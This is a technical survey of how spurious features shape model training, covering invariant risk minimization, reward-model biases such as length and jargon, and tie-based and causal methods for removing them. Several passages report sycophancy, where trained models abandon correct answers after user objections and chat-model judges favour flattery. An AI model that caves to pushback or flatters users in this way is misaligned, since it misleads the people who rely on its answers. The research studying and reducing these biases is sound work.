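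For example, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error. The best colour rule on average outputs 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. But the best output for red would be 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so the gradients are +0.07 and −0.07. A shape rule that outputs 0.5 and −0.5 has zero gradient in both environments. The colour rule has the lower total loss, 0.51 against 0.75, but its penalty is λ × 0.0098. The objective is therefore lower for the shape rule only if λ is above about 24.

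If colour had matched the label 84 percent of the time in one environment and 86 percent in the other, λ would have had to exceed about 612. The penalty shrinks with the square of the difference between environments, so similar environments provide only a weak signal. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

### How many environments are enough

The coloured digits have just one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies what happens with more. In its model, the features have normally distributed noise, and the label shifts the average of each one. An invariant feature's shift is the same in every environment, while a spurious feature's shift depends on the environment. The paper assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a shortage of examples.

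If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, the exact IRM objective finds the best invariant rule only when there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, it can combine several unstable features into one that looks stable. Suppose that colour and stroke thickness are both spurious and equally noisy. The correct label shifts colour by 3 and thickness by 1 in one environment, and colour by 1 and thickness by 3 in another. Their sum shifts by 4 in both environments, so it looks stable. In a new environment with shifts of −3 and −1, the sum shifts by −4 and indicates the wrong label. A third training environment with shifts of 1 and 1 would have ruled out the sum, because there it shifts by only 2.

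With too few environments, rules of this kind also have a lower training loss than the best invariant rule, so the objective favours them. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the spurious features are predictive enough, some of these rules make fewer training errors than the best invariant rule without using any invariant features.

Kamath and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for a simplified version of the coloured digits, in which shape and colour are each a single bit. Any two environments with different colour statistics are enough for the exact objective to find every invariant rule. This fits the pattern, since there are two environments and only one spurious feature. Text has far more surface features, including length, formatting, vocabulary and tone, and many of them vary together.

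For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that adding environments may not help unless they nearly cover the range of possible ones. They constructed a model that ignores spurious features close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. When there are many spurious dimensions, its penalty is extremely small, so it looks almost perfectly invariant. But it is almost always wrong in a distant environment where the spurious correlations are reversed. The theorem shows that such low-penalty solutions exist, not that gradient descent would find them. Whether it would depends on the network's inductive bias.

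### When the practical penalty misses the invariance

IRMv1 can fail even when the environments are suitable. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, shape matches the label 90 percent of the time, and colour matches it 80 percent of the time in one environment and 75 percent in the other. The exact IRM objective finds the shape rule, but IRMv1 with a very large λ relies on colour even more than ordinary training does.

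| Method | Loss in first training environment | Loss in second training environment | Loss when colour matches 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three rules make the same yes-or-no decisions here and differ only in their confidence. The penalty is at fault because it checks only one overall scaling factor per environment, while true invariance requires the right answer at every output value. The IRMv1 rule outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate label +1, and 0.29 when only shape does. The average labels for these cases are about 0.95 and 0.38 in the first environment, and about 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The rule is slightly overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. These errors cancel in both environments, so the gradient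 is zero.

Adding environments of the same kind would not fix this. Kamath and colleagues show that the practical version, IRMv1, chooses the same rule however many training environments are added, as long as colour is wrong less than 28 percent of the time in each. When they trained real networks on the problem, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training rather than worse, so the theoretical failure appeared only in part.

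Flexible models can also keep the penalty low while using spurious features. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove that a model with a low training loss must also have a small gradient penalty, whatever features it uses. If the environments are similar and a large network can fit them all well with spurious features, the penalty has almost no effect on training. This matters for language models, which have enough weights to fit most fine-tuning data closely. Yoshida and Slavakis reduce the problem by applying the penalty to imaginary environments that exaggerate the differences between the real ones, which improved results on several image datasets.

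*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* cites a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz across a broader suite of image tasks. When models were selected carefully and fairly, neither IRM nor similar methods consistently outperformed ordinary training.

### Variety and the separation measure γ

Rosenfeld and colleagues count environments, but a count doesn't show how much the environments differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the difference with a number γ, the separation. For each value of the invariant features, they average each spurious feature within every environment and take the largest gap between any two environments' averages on any one feature. γ is the root mean square of this gap over all values of the invariant features.

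The main results assume that all variables are jointly Gaussian (normally distributed, with linear relationships) and that the label is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise. The invariant features have the same distribution everywhere. For the result that involves γ directly, environments differ only in how strongly the label shifts each spurious feature. If these shifts are the same in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is roughly

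n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²),

where d is the total number of feature dimensions, k is the number of invariant ones and |E| is the number of environments. Below about half of n*, every method has a large error in some case. Above about twice n*, the best method's error falls steadily as data accumulate.

Multiplying both sides by |E| gives the total number of examples needed, which depends on γ but not on the number of environments. Halving γ quadruples this total. Spreading the same number of examples over more environments helps only if the new environments raise γ or vary something the old ones held constant, so two very different sources can be more useful than ten similar ones.

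The formula also requires every spurious direction to vary, which γ alone doesn't guarantee. Because γ uses the largest gap, it can be large when one feature varies a lot and another doesn't vary at all. The environments would then rule out only the first feature. Zhou and colleagues therefore require every spurious direction, including combinations such as the sum of colour and thickness, to differ enough between some pair of environments. Meeting this condition in full takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, which matches the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The number of environments therefore still matters, even when they vary a lot.

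Fewer environments can suffice when the spurious variation has a simpler structure. Zhou and colleagues' artificial datasets had 16 spurious dimensions by default but only four environments. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that their method identified from 20 to 100 percent. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 examples raised that share from 70 to 100 percent.

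Making the training environments more different raised IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group of coloured-digit images from 61 to 84 percent, and that of ordinary training from 54 to 76 percent. IRM was already ahead when the environments were identical, so comparing environments cannot explain that initial lead. In tests on photographs of faces and birds, the more varied setting also had a weaker spurious correlation overall, so the improvements there are poor evidence that variety itself helps.

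### When the invariance is there but too hard to find

Even if the data determine the invariant features, a learner may be unable to find them in a reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets with a single invariant direction. An exhaustive search could find it from a moderate number of examples, but the search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They prove that any fast algorithm that found the direction from a similar amount of data would also solve a certain sparse-recovery problem, that of finding a few relevant variables among many.

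The result depends on that problem being hard, which Zhou and colleagues assume. They motivate the assumption with planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Researchers widely believe planted clique is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from its hardness. The barrier can arise with just two clearly different environments, and it does not depend on the environments being few or similar.

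This is also a worst case. Zhou and colleagues list conditions under which efficient methods do work, for example when the spurious features' simple correlations with the label vary across settings and those of the invariant features stay constant. The coloured digits roughly meet that condition. In their artificial hard cases, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. For a developer, this means that having data that determine the invariant solution is necessary but not sufficient for learning it. If a fast learner cannot find that solution, its inductive bias still decides what it learns instead.

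### Shortcuts in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created spurious features in each dataset in three ways. In the first, they inserted a meaningless word that depended on the label. In the second, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they selected examples so that a feature already in the text was spuriously correlated with the label. The strength of each correlation differed between two training environments, and its direction was reversed in the test data.

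IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. With inserted words that depended on the label, for example, accuracy on book reviews rose from 11.7 to 67.2 percent. On data like the training data, IRM did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse. As the theory predicts, IRM's advantage tended to grow as the environments differed more, and IRM reduces to ordinary training when they are identical.

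Grunenwald and colleagues also tried correlations closer to those in real data. They trained classifiers to identify which of two professions a person had from a short biography. The person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99 percent of biographies in one training environment and 80 percent in the other. When the correlation was reversed at test time, IRM raised average accuracy from 43 to 79 percent.

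Another test inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A model trained the ordinary way was 87 percent accurate when the name's usual sentiment matched the review's and 57 percent accurate when it did not. A strong IRM penalty changed these figures to 73 and 67 percent but lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews from 76 to 72 percent. The names probably carried some meaning from pretraining, which may make them harder to discard cleanly than a meaningless word.

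These are the clearest successes for IRM on text, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters knew the spurious feature and built environments in which it varied. They also trained only a single linear layer on a small, frozen language model, which left few unintended ways to satisfy the penalty. Earlier studies they review used natural divisions, such as genres of text, and found little or no consistent benefit.

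### What could count as an environment in alignment data

Developers could divide instruction and preference data into environments by source, date, language, subject or group of annotators. For an agent that plays games, the environments could be different levels. A division is useful only if a spurious feature predicts the label better in some environments than in others, while the intended feature's relationship to the label stays the same. Developers seldom receive data divided this way, and they usually mix and shuffle their data before training.

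Some ways of dividing the data would also achieve nothing. In the online shop's data, every preferred answer was both accurate and polite, so politeness predicts the label perfectly in any subset. In Olmo 3's preference pairs, the larger of two models wrote every preferred answer, and this would still be true within each group if the pairs were divided by subject.

One response is to let an algorithm find the groups. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) divides the data automatically during reinforcement learning and reduces the differences in performance between groups. Its method outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for general assistants and summarisation. But the proof by Lin and colleagues applies here too, so without outside information, what the algorithm treats as invariant depends partly on the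 assumptions built into it. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping side information such as times and places, which is often easy to record and can help a learner reconstruct useful environments.

Developers can also create environments deliberately. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote many versions of each request, some multiple-choice questions and others open-ended prompts, including ones disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The model should behave the same way across all of them. Unlike in the digit experiment, the developers already know which feature should not matter, and they use the different versions to make the model ignore it.

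Their results show a further difficulty, which arises because a program can reliably check multiple-choice answers, while another language model has to judge open-ended ones and can be fooled. A penalty on performance differences between versions can then lower performance on the multiple-choice ones, since that also closes the gap. Wang and colleagues instead hold performance on the multiple-choice versions fixed as a target and adjust only the open-ended ones.

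They compared the methods on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and counted a safety request as correct only if the model handled every version of it properly. On new kinds of prompts, the model scored 13.7 percent without a penalty, 8.8 percent with the ordinary penalty and 60.8 percent with the fixed target. On mathematics problems, where programs can check most answers, the ordinary penalty made little difference.

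The features that are invariant across environments can also differ from the ones developers want the model to learn. If every source of preference data favours confident-sounding answers to the same degree, a method like IRM will treat that bias as invariant, just as it does accuracy. It may also discard honesty about uncertainty if some sources reward it more than others. The way the data is divided into environments determines which features vary, so whoever divides it helps to choose the model's values.

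## Length, flattery and other accidental features in preference data

Preference data contain many spurious features that nobody planned, unlike the coloured digits, which had one that the experimenters added deliberately. The best known are length and sycophancy. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that an answer's length correlates with its label in preference datasets, and Sharma and colleagues documented trained models' tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built on both studies and measured five such features separately.

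### What reward models respond to

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had a language model rewrite an answer to each query to add or increase that feature, leaving the rest roughly the same. Three people, four reward models and three general-purpose chat models judged each pair of answers.

The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1 percent. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15 percent for lists, because people liked lists too.

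The reward models' training data explain part of this. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. That is barely above chance, yet the reward models favoured jargon much more often than people did. The reward models did not favour flattery more often than people did, but the chat models chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, against about 50 percent for people. A developer who uses such chat models to label preference data may therefore add a bias that human labellers would not.

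Reward models still had these problems in September 2026. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on pairs of answers where style favored the one human voters rejected. The models agreed with the voters on 20 to 51 percent of pairs, and guessing would have scored 50 percent. The test used only hard cases, so these figures are weak evidence of average accuracy, but they show that style usually outweighs content when the two conflict.

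### Sycophancy from data without sycophantic examples

A model can pick up a feature that isn't visible in any single training pair. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that they all answered correctly, then objected to the answer in 11 wordings. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent of the time after DPO.

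About half of that model's preference pairs take the preferred answer from the large Qwen3 model and the rejected answer from the small one. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate of giving in was 35 percent. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6 percent, although the prompts and answers were the same.

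The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why. Since the label records only which model wrote each answer, the reward that best predicts it is

r(y) = ln( p_large(y) / p_small(y) ),

where p_large(y) and p_small(y) are the probabilities that the two models write answer y. DPO therefore pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including its readiness to give in. In 15 training runs with other pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates.

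Only 4 percent of the full dataset is multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. The data therefore contain almost no direct evidence about how to respond to objections, so how the student extends the difference between its teachers to objections depends on its inductive bias and earlier training. The increase also depends on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that learn from both produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

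### Two ways for a spurious feature to gain weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out when DPO gives weight to a feature that should not count. They study a log-linear policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. They assume that score differences stay small and that no feature is an exact combination of the others.

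With one wanted feature c, such as accuracy, and one spurious feature s, such as length, the weight that training adds to the spurious feature is

w_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc · μ_s − Σ_cs · μ_c) / (Σ_cc · Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

Here μ_s is the average amount by which the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one in length, and μ_c is the same average for accuracy. Σ_cc and Σ_ss are the average squared differences in accuracy and length, and Σ_cs is the average product of the two differences. The first term in the numerator, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias, is large when length predicts the winner directly. The second term, which they call leakage, appears when length correlates with accuracy.

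The table applies the formula to pairs that differ by exactly 1 in both features, with β = 1. The more accurate answer wins 60 percent of the time in every row.

| How often the longer answer wins | How often the more accurate answer is also longer | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 55% | 75% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 60% | 75% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

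The first row has only mean bias, and the second has only leakage. In the second row, longer answers are usually more accurate but win only half the time, so the model learns to penalize length.

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is nonzero except where the terms happen to cancel, as in the third row. The terms also cancel systematically if labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, accuracy alone determines the true score, and the model detects accuracy perfectly. Length then gets no weight, even if it correlates with accuracy. Real data probably violate these conditions, because some labellers like long answers and a network detects accuracy only imperfectly. The best fit uses length if it carries extra information about which answer won.

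More data of the same kind does not help, because the averages in the formula are properties of the data source. Moya and colleagues split the error in deployment into a part that shrinks with more examples and a part that remains even with unlimited data. The second part does harm only if the spurious feature's relationship to quality changes after training. They tested this on a small neural network by reversing the correlation. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the team's post on the forum LessWrong, reports that accuracy stayed at about 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

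In this setting the data determine the weight on length, but it is not the weight developers want. Stronger correlations lead to a different failure, in which the data do not determine the weight.

### Two weights and one equation

Suppose the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair. The two answers always differ by 1 in accuracy and by 1 in length, and that answer wins 88 percent of the time. A reward model gives *a* points per unit of accuracy and *l* points per unit of length. As with the shop's data, the labels fix only the sum, *a* + *l* = 2, so the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit.

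*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) calls this a failure of latent positivity, the condition that every combination of the relevant features can occur in the data. If the correlation is strong but not perfect, the two effects can be separated, but estimating them reliably may take a great many examples.

Gradient descent from (0, 0) again ends at equal weights, (1, 1), so the model gives the same score to a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one.

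Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. A coin toss decides which answer to label as preferred, and the training method stays the same. In the example, a tie consists of two equally accurate answers, one longer than the other. The longer answer wins half the time, but a model with length weight *l* predicts that it wins with probability σ(*l*). The average loss on ties is

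−½ · [log σ(*l*) + log σ(−*l*)],

which is 0.69 when *l* is 0, 0.81 when *l* is 1, and 1.13 when *l* is 2. Only *l* = 0 minimises it. Since the ordinary pairs still require *a* + *l* = 2, the only weights that fit everything are (2, 0).

A tie therefore specifies a feature invariance directly, by requiring two scores to be equal, whereas invariant risk minimization has to infer one from differences between environments. The LessWrong post points out that an ordinary preference is a looser constraint, because it only requires one score to be higher than the other.

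In less extreme data, the ordinary pairs may themselves favour a nonzero length weight. Ties then reduce the weight without removing it. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, the remaining fraction is at most

αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²),

where α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ₀ and σ² are the average squared spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. If 30 percent of the pairs are ties and their squared differences are five times as large, at most 32 percent of the spurious weight remains. If the differences are no larger than in ordinary pairs, up to 70 percent may remain.

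### Counterfactual pairs and the risk of overshooting

Counterfactual augmentation is a related method that changes one feature of an answer and adds the result to the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original answer as the preferred one. Fine-tuning on these pairs lowered the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, two features that the original models had not favoured more than people did.

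The two-weight model can reproduce this overshoot. Suppose each new pair contains a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, and the accurate answer is always preferred. The ordinary pairs hold *a* + *l* at 2, while the new pairs reward an ever larger *a* − *l*. The weights pass (2, 0) and continue to (3, −1) and beyond, so the model starts to penalise length. According to the LessWrong post, such one-sided preferences have no natural stopping point, whereas the loss on ties is lowest at a weight of zero. However, each one-sided pair reduces an unwanted weight more than a tie does, especially when the weight is already small.

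A developer can also edit a finished reward model. Liu and colleagues estimate which direction in the network's internal representation varies with length, confidence or another chosen attribute, and reduce the final layer's dependence on that direction. On their style-conflict test, the edits raised average accuracy from 33 to 51 percent, which is still close to chance. A method that retrains on extra pairs reached 38 percent.

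### Ties in language models

In the first language-model test of ties, Moya and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data.

| Training data | Test like the training data | Irrelevant details uninformative | Irrelevant details misleading |
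|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so the number of examples cannot explain the gap between 77 and 87 percent. Some ties are evidently more useful than others. A sequel, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), examines this difference.

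The sequel's method first trains a model on ordinary pairs alone, then uses it to score both answers in each candidate tie. If the scores are equal, the tie produces no gradient. If they differ by a margin *m*, the tie produces a gradient proportional to tanh(*m*/2).

The most accurate selection rule estimates each tie's influence, which is how much adding the tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious features. Influence also depends on how the remaining weights readjust, and a few ties can increase the reliance. Estimating influence takes a lot of computation for a large network, so the sequel proposes the simpler rule of choosing the ties with the largest absolute margins. If the spurious differences follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie with margin *m* has an expected benefit proportional to *m* · tanh(*m*/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 12 times the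 expected benefit of a tie with a margin of 0.5.

The sequel tested the rules on a new version of the hotel task and on pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer to a risky request. In the second task the safe answer was always the preferred one, and it nearly always contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer without its diamonds. Each model trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs and could also use 2,000 ties. The table shows accuracy after the experimenters reversed the spurious correlation.

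| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights, hotels | 75% | 92% | 95% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, emojis | 59% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen, 4 billion weights, hotels | 27% | 63% | 82% |
| Qwen, 4 billion weights, emojis | 63% | 71% | 80% |

Without ties, the Llama model scored 31 percent on hotels and the Qwen model 13 percent. The Qwen figures are less certain because they come from a single run. Estimating influence did slightly better than the margin rule for Qwen on hotels and slightly worse on emojis, so the margin rule, which takes less compute, is a reasonable default.

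Ties can lower accuracy on familiar data when the spurious feature is helpful there. With all 2,000 ties, the Llama model's accuracy on emoji pairs like those in training fell from 96 to 93 percent, though its accuracy on hotels did not fall. The starting point for training also mattered. A Llama model trained with ties from its original weights reached 95 percent on the reversed hotel test, but one that had already trained on the ordinary pairs reached only 80 percent. Ties raised the second model's accuracy, but it also scored equally good hotels further apart than before, so the improvement did not mean that it had stopped using the irrelevant details.

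### Knowing which feature to vary

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the spurious feature and had a program that could change it without affecting quality. Meeting both conditions can be hard in practice, as with sycophancy in Olmo 3. Reading the preference pairs would not have revealed the sycophancy, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. Blank and colleagues found it by testing trained models in conversations that the data barely covered.

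Neutralising a known feature can also shift the bias to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. The rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy did not occur without the penalty. They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish these two outcomes, and recommend measuring several features in the answers that the model writes after training.

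Ties might avoid some of this, because one tie can vary many features at once. The LessWrong post argues that developers don't need to name a spurious feature, as long as some of their ties differ in it. Developers could ask a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, or keep the pairs that labellers call equally good. This follows from the theory, but the published experiments have not tested it on natural preference data.

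Someone still has to judge that two answers are equally good. One existing method avoids this by treating two answers written for other prompts as a tie, since neither addresses the question. But such answers usually differ in content as well as style, so the sequel's theory does not cover them. Mistaken judgments can do more damage. In the two-weight example, a judge swayed by length might call a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one equally good. That tie requires *a* = *l*, and together with *a* + *l* = 2 it leaves (1, 1) as the only fit, so the ties would force the model to keep the reliance on length that they were meant to remove.

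## What can be recovered from annotators who disagree

Differences between annotators could provide the variety that preference data usually lack. One annotator may like long answers and another may dislike them, while both want accurate ones. If developers record who gave each label, they might be able to separate the preferences that all annotators share from personal quirks. In practice, developers usually pool the labels and train one reward model on them, and its ranking can contradict the majority's preference.

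### Hidden factors behind a text

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that treats data such as text or images as the product of hidden factors, and studies when a learner can recover them. The hidden factors of a chatbot's answer might include its accuracy, completeness, length and tone. A reward model that received only the intended factors as input would be invariant to the others.

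Text alone generally does not determine its hidden factors, even when those factors are independent of one another, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999. Suppose accuracy and length are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same distribution. A learner that sees only texts therefore cannot tell whether accuracy and length produced them or these two mixtures did. A reward model that relied on one of the mixtures would be sensitive to length, even though its input looked like a single unmixed factor.

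A learner therefore needs further assumptions. If the data were a linear mixture of independent, non-normal factors, the learner could separate the factors. Other results assume that the factors' distributions differ between data sources, or that the factors combine only in limited ways. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to reward models and proves one theorem for developers who can measure a spurious feature and another for those who cannot.

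### When developers can measure the spurious feature

The marker theorem requires an observable marker of the spurious feature, such as an answer's word count or the presence of a certain phrase. Ng and colleagues divide the hidden factors into those that depend statistically on the marker and those that are independent of it. They assume that the text preserves all the factors, and that any event involving the spurious ones is more probable at some value of the marker than at another. A learner can then recover a representation that contains exactly the information in the independent factors. The representation may mix these factors together, so no single number in it necessarily corresponds to a factor such as accuracy.

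The proof is by contradiction. The learner looks for a representation with the same distribution at every value of the marker. If the representation still depended on a spurious factor, some range of the representation's values would be more common at one marker value than at another, so the distributions would differ. Two marker values, such as "long" and "short", can be enough.

The independence condition can make the method discard a quality developers want. For example, if length is the marker, the method treats completeness as spurious because complete answers tend to be longer.

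Ng and colleagues built a reward model, CARD, on this theorem. On artificial data, the recovered block and the true one predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. They then ran tests on two kinds of text. In one, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to answers in the training data, mostly to correct ones. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy as the researchers varied these correlations in the test data.

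| Reward model | Agreeing phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for depending on the marker | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Separating the factors explains only part of the gain on shoe reviews. A reward model trained on CARD's whole representation, including the spurious part, already reached 55 percent. The separation had a clearer effect on a direct measure of bias: 0.15 with the independent factors alone and 0.42 with all of them. The phrase test seems to violate the theorem's independence condition, because the phrase appeared mostly in correct answers.

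### When only the annotators differ

The shared-factor theorem does not require developers to know the spurious feature. It assumes that each annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise, with zero weight on the factors that the annotator ignores. In Ng and colleagues' example, one annotator relies on factors {1, 2, 3, 4} and another on {3, 4, 5}, so they share {3, 4}. A learner can recover the shared factors as a block if the texts and annotators vary enough. There must be at least as many annotators with linearly independent weights as there are factors, so the five factors in this example would require at least five annotators.

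The rewards alone determine the factors only up to a linear mixture. The proof excludes some mixtures by limiting the learner to at most as many factors for each annotator as that annotator really uses. If the learner replaces factor 3 with the sum of factors 1 and 3, it must subtract factor 1 to reproduce the second annotator's rewards. This takes four factors instead of three, so the rule excludes the mixture. Replacing factor 3 with the sum of factors 3 and 4 adds no factors for either annotator, so the rule allows it. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery of the pair {3, 4}, but not of each factor separately.

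A developer would not know how many factors each annotator uses, and would have to approximate the rule with a general penalty on complexity. That penalty is an inductive bias, so the labels alone do not fully determine the shared factors.

The factors that all annotators share are the intended ones only if every annotator also cares about every intended factor and no spurious factor influences all the annotators. If all of them favour confident-sounding answers, we cannot tell from their labels that confidence is a bias while accuracy is a value, just as we cannot find a bias by comparing environments if it is equally strong in all of them. A single annotator who ignores accuracy removes it from the shared set, so adding annotators can eliminate values as well as biases.

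The theorem also assumes that developers observe each annotator's noisy reward for an answer as a number, whereas preference data contain only comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, enough comparisons from one annotator would determine that person's reward differences, so a version of the theorem for comparisons seems plausible, but Ng and colleagues do not prove one. Such a version could not recover the prompt's topic, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, as the per-prompt constant does. It would need many labels from each annotator, with the annotator's identity attached. All the experiments supplied a marker, so they did not test the shared-factor theorem.

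### A reward model in two parts

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a reward model that needs no marker during training. It splits a language model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor predicts the preference labels from the non-causal part, and training changes the network so that these predictions fail. Penalties limit the information in each part, and another term requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation.

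Their theorem resembles the marker theorem, with environments in place of marker values. The environments must change only the spurious factors, and the reward must depend on the causal factors in the same way in every environment. The learned causal part must have the same distribution across environments and contain enough information to predict the reward.

CausalRM trains without environment labels, and no term in its training objective enforces the equal distributions, so the theorem does not guarantee that the method finds the causal factors. Lin and colleagues proved with the coloured digits that pooled examples may not be enough to identify the invariant feature. The second predictor does not solve this problem, because it removes whatever predicts the labels from the non-causal part. If length predicts the labels, the second predictor pushes length towards the causal part.

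The method nevertheless did well in tests. In one, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred answers and 20 percent of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase opened 30 percent of both, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher.

| Test data | Ordinary reward model | CausalRM |
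|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar datasets | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, new datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar dataset | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, new datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Dialogue with the added phrase, familiar dataset | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue with the added phrase, new datasets | 53.9% | 61.2% |

CausalRM also responded more reliably to a change that should matter. When the experimenters replaced the correct final answer of a mathematics solution with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged, its reward fell in 86 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for the ordinary model.

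Much of the robustness seems to come from compression. A model with a single compressed part scored 66.8 percent on the familiar dialogue data with the added phrase, so compression alone gave 7.6 of the 11.4 points that CausalRM gained over the ordinary model. Compression is an inductive bias towards keeping little information, and it helped here because the phrase was less useful than the content of the answers. It might do harm if the spurious feature were easier to encode, as politeness was for the shop's assistant.

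### Which assumptions real data could meet

Developers can easily count words, detect stock phrases and store an identifier for each annotator, but it is harder to ensure that different annotators judge comparable answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that users often rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts, for example, may ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. Their labels then do not show what they would prefer on everyday questions, or what other people would prefer on medical ones.

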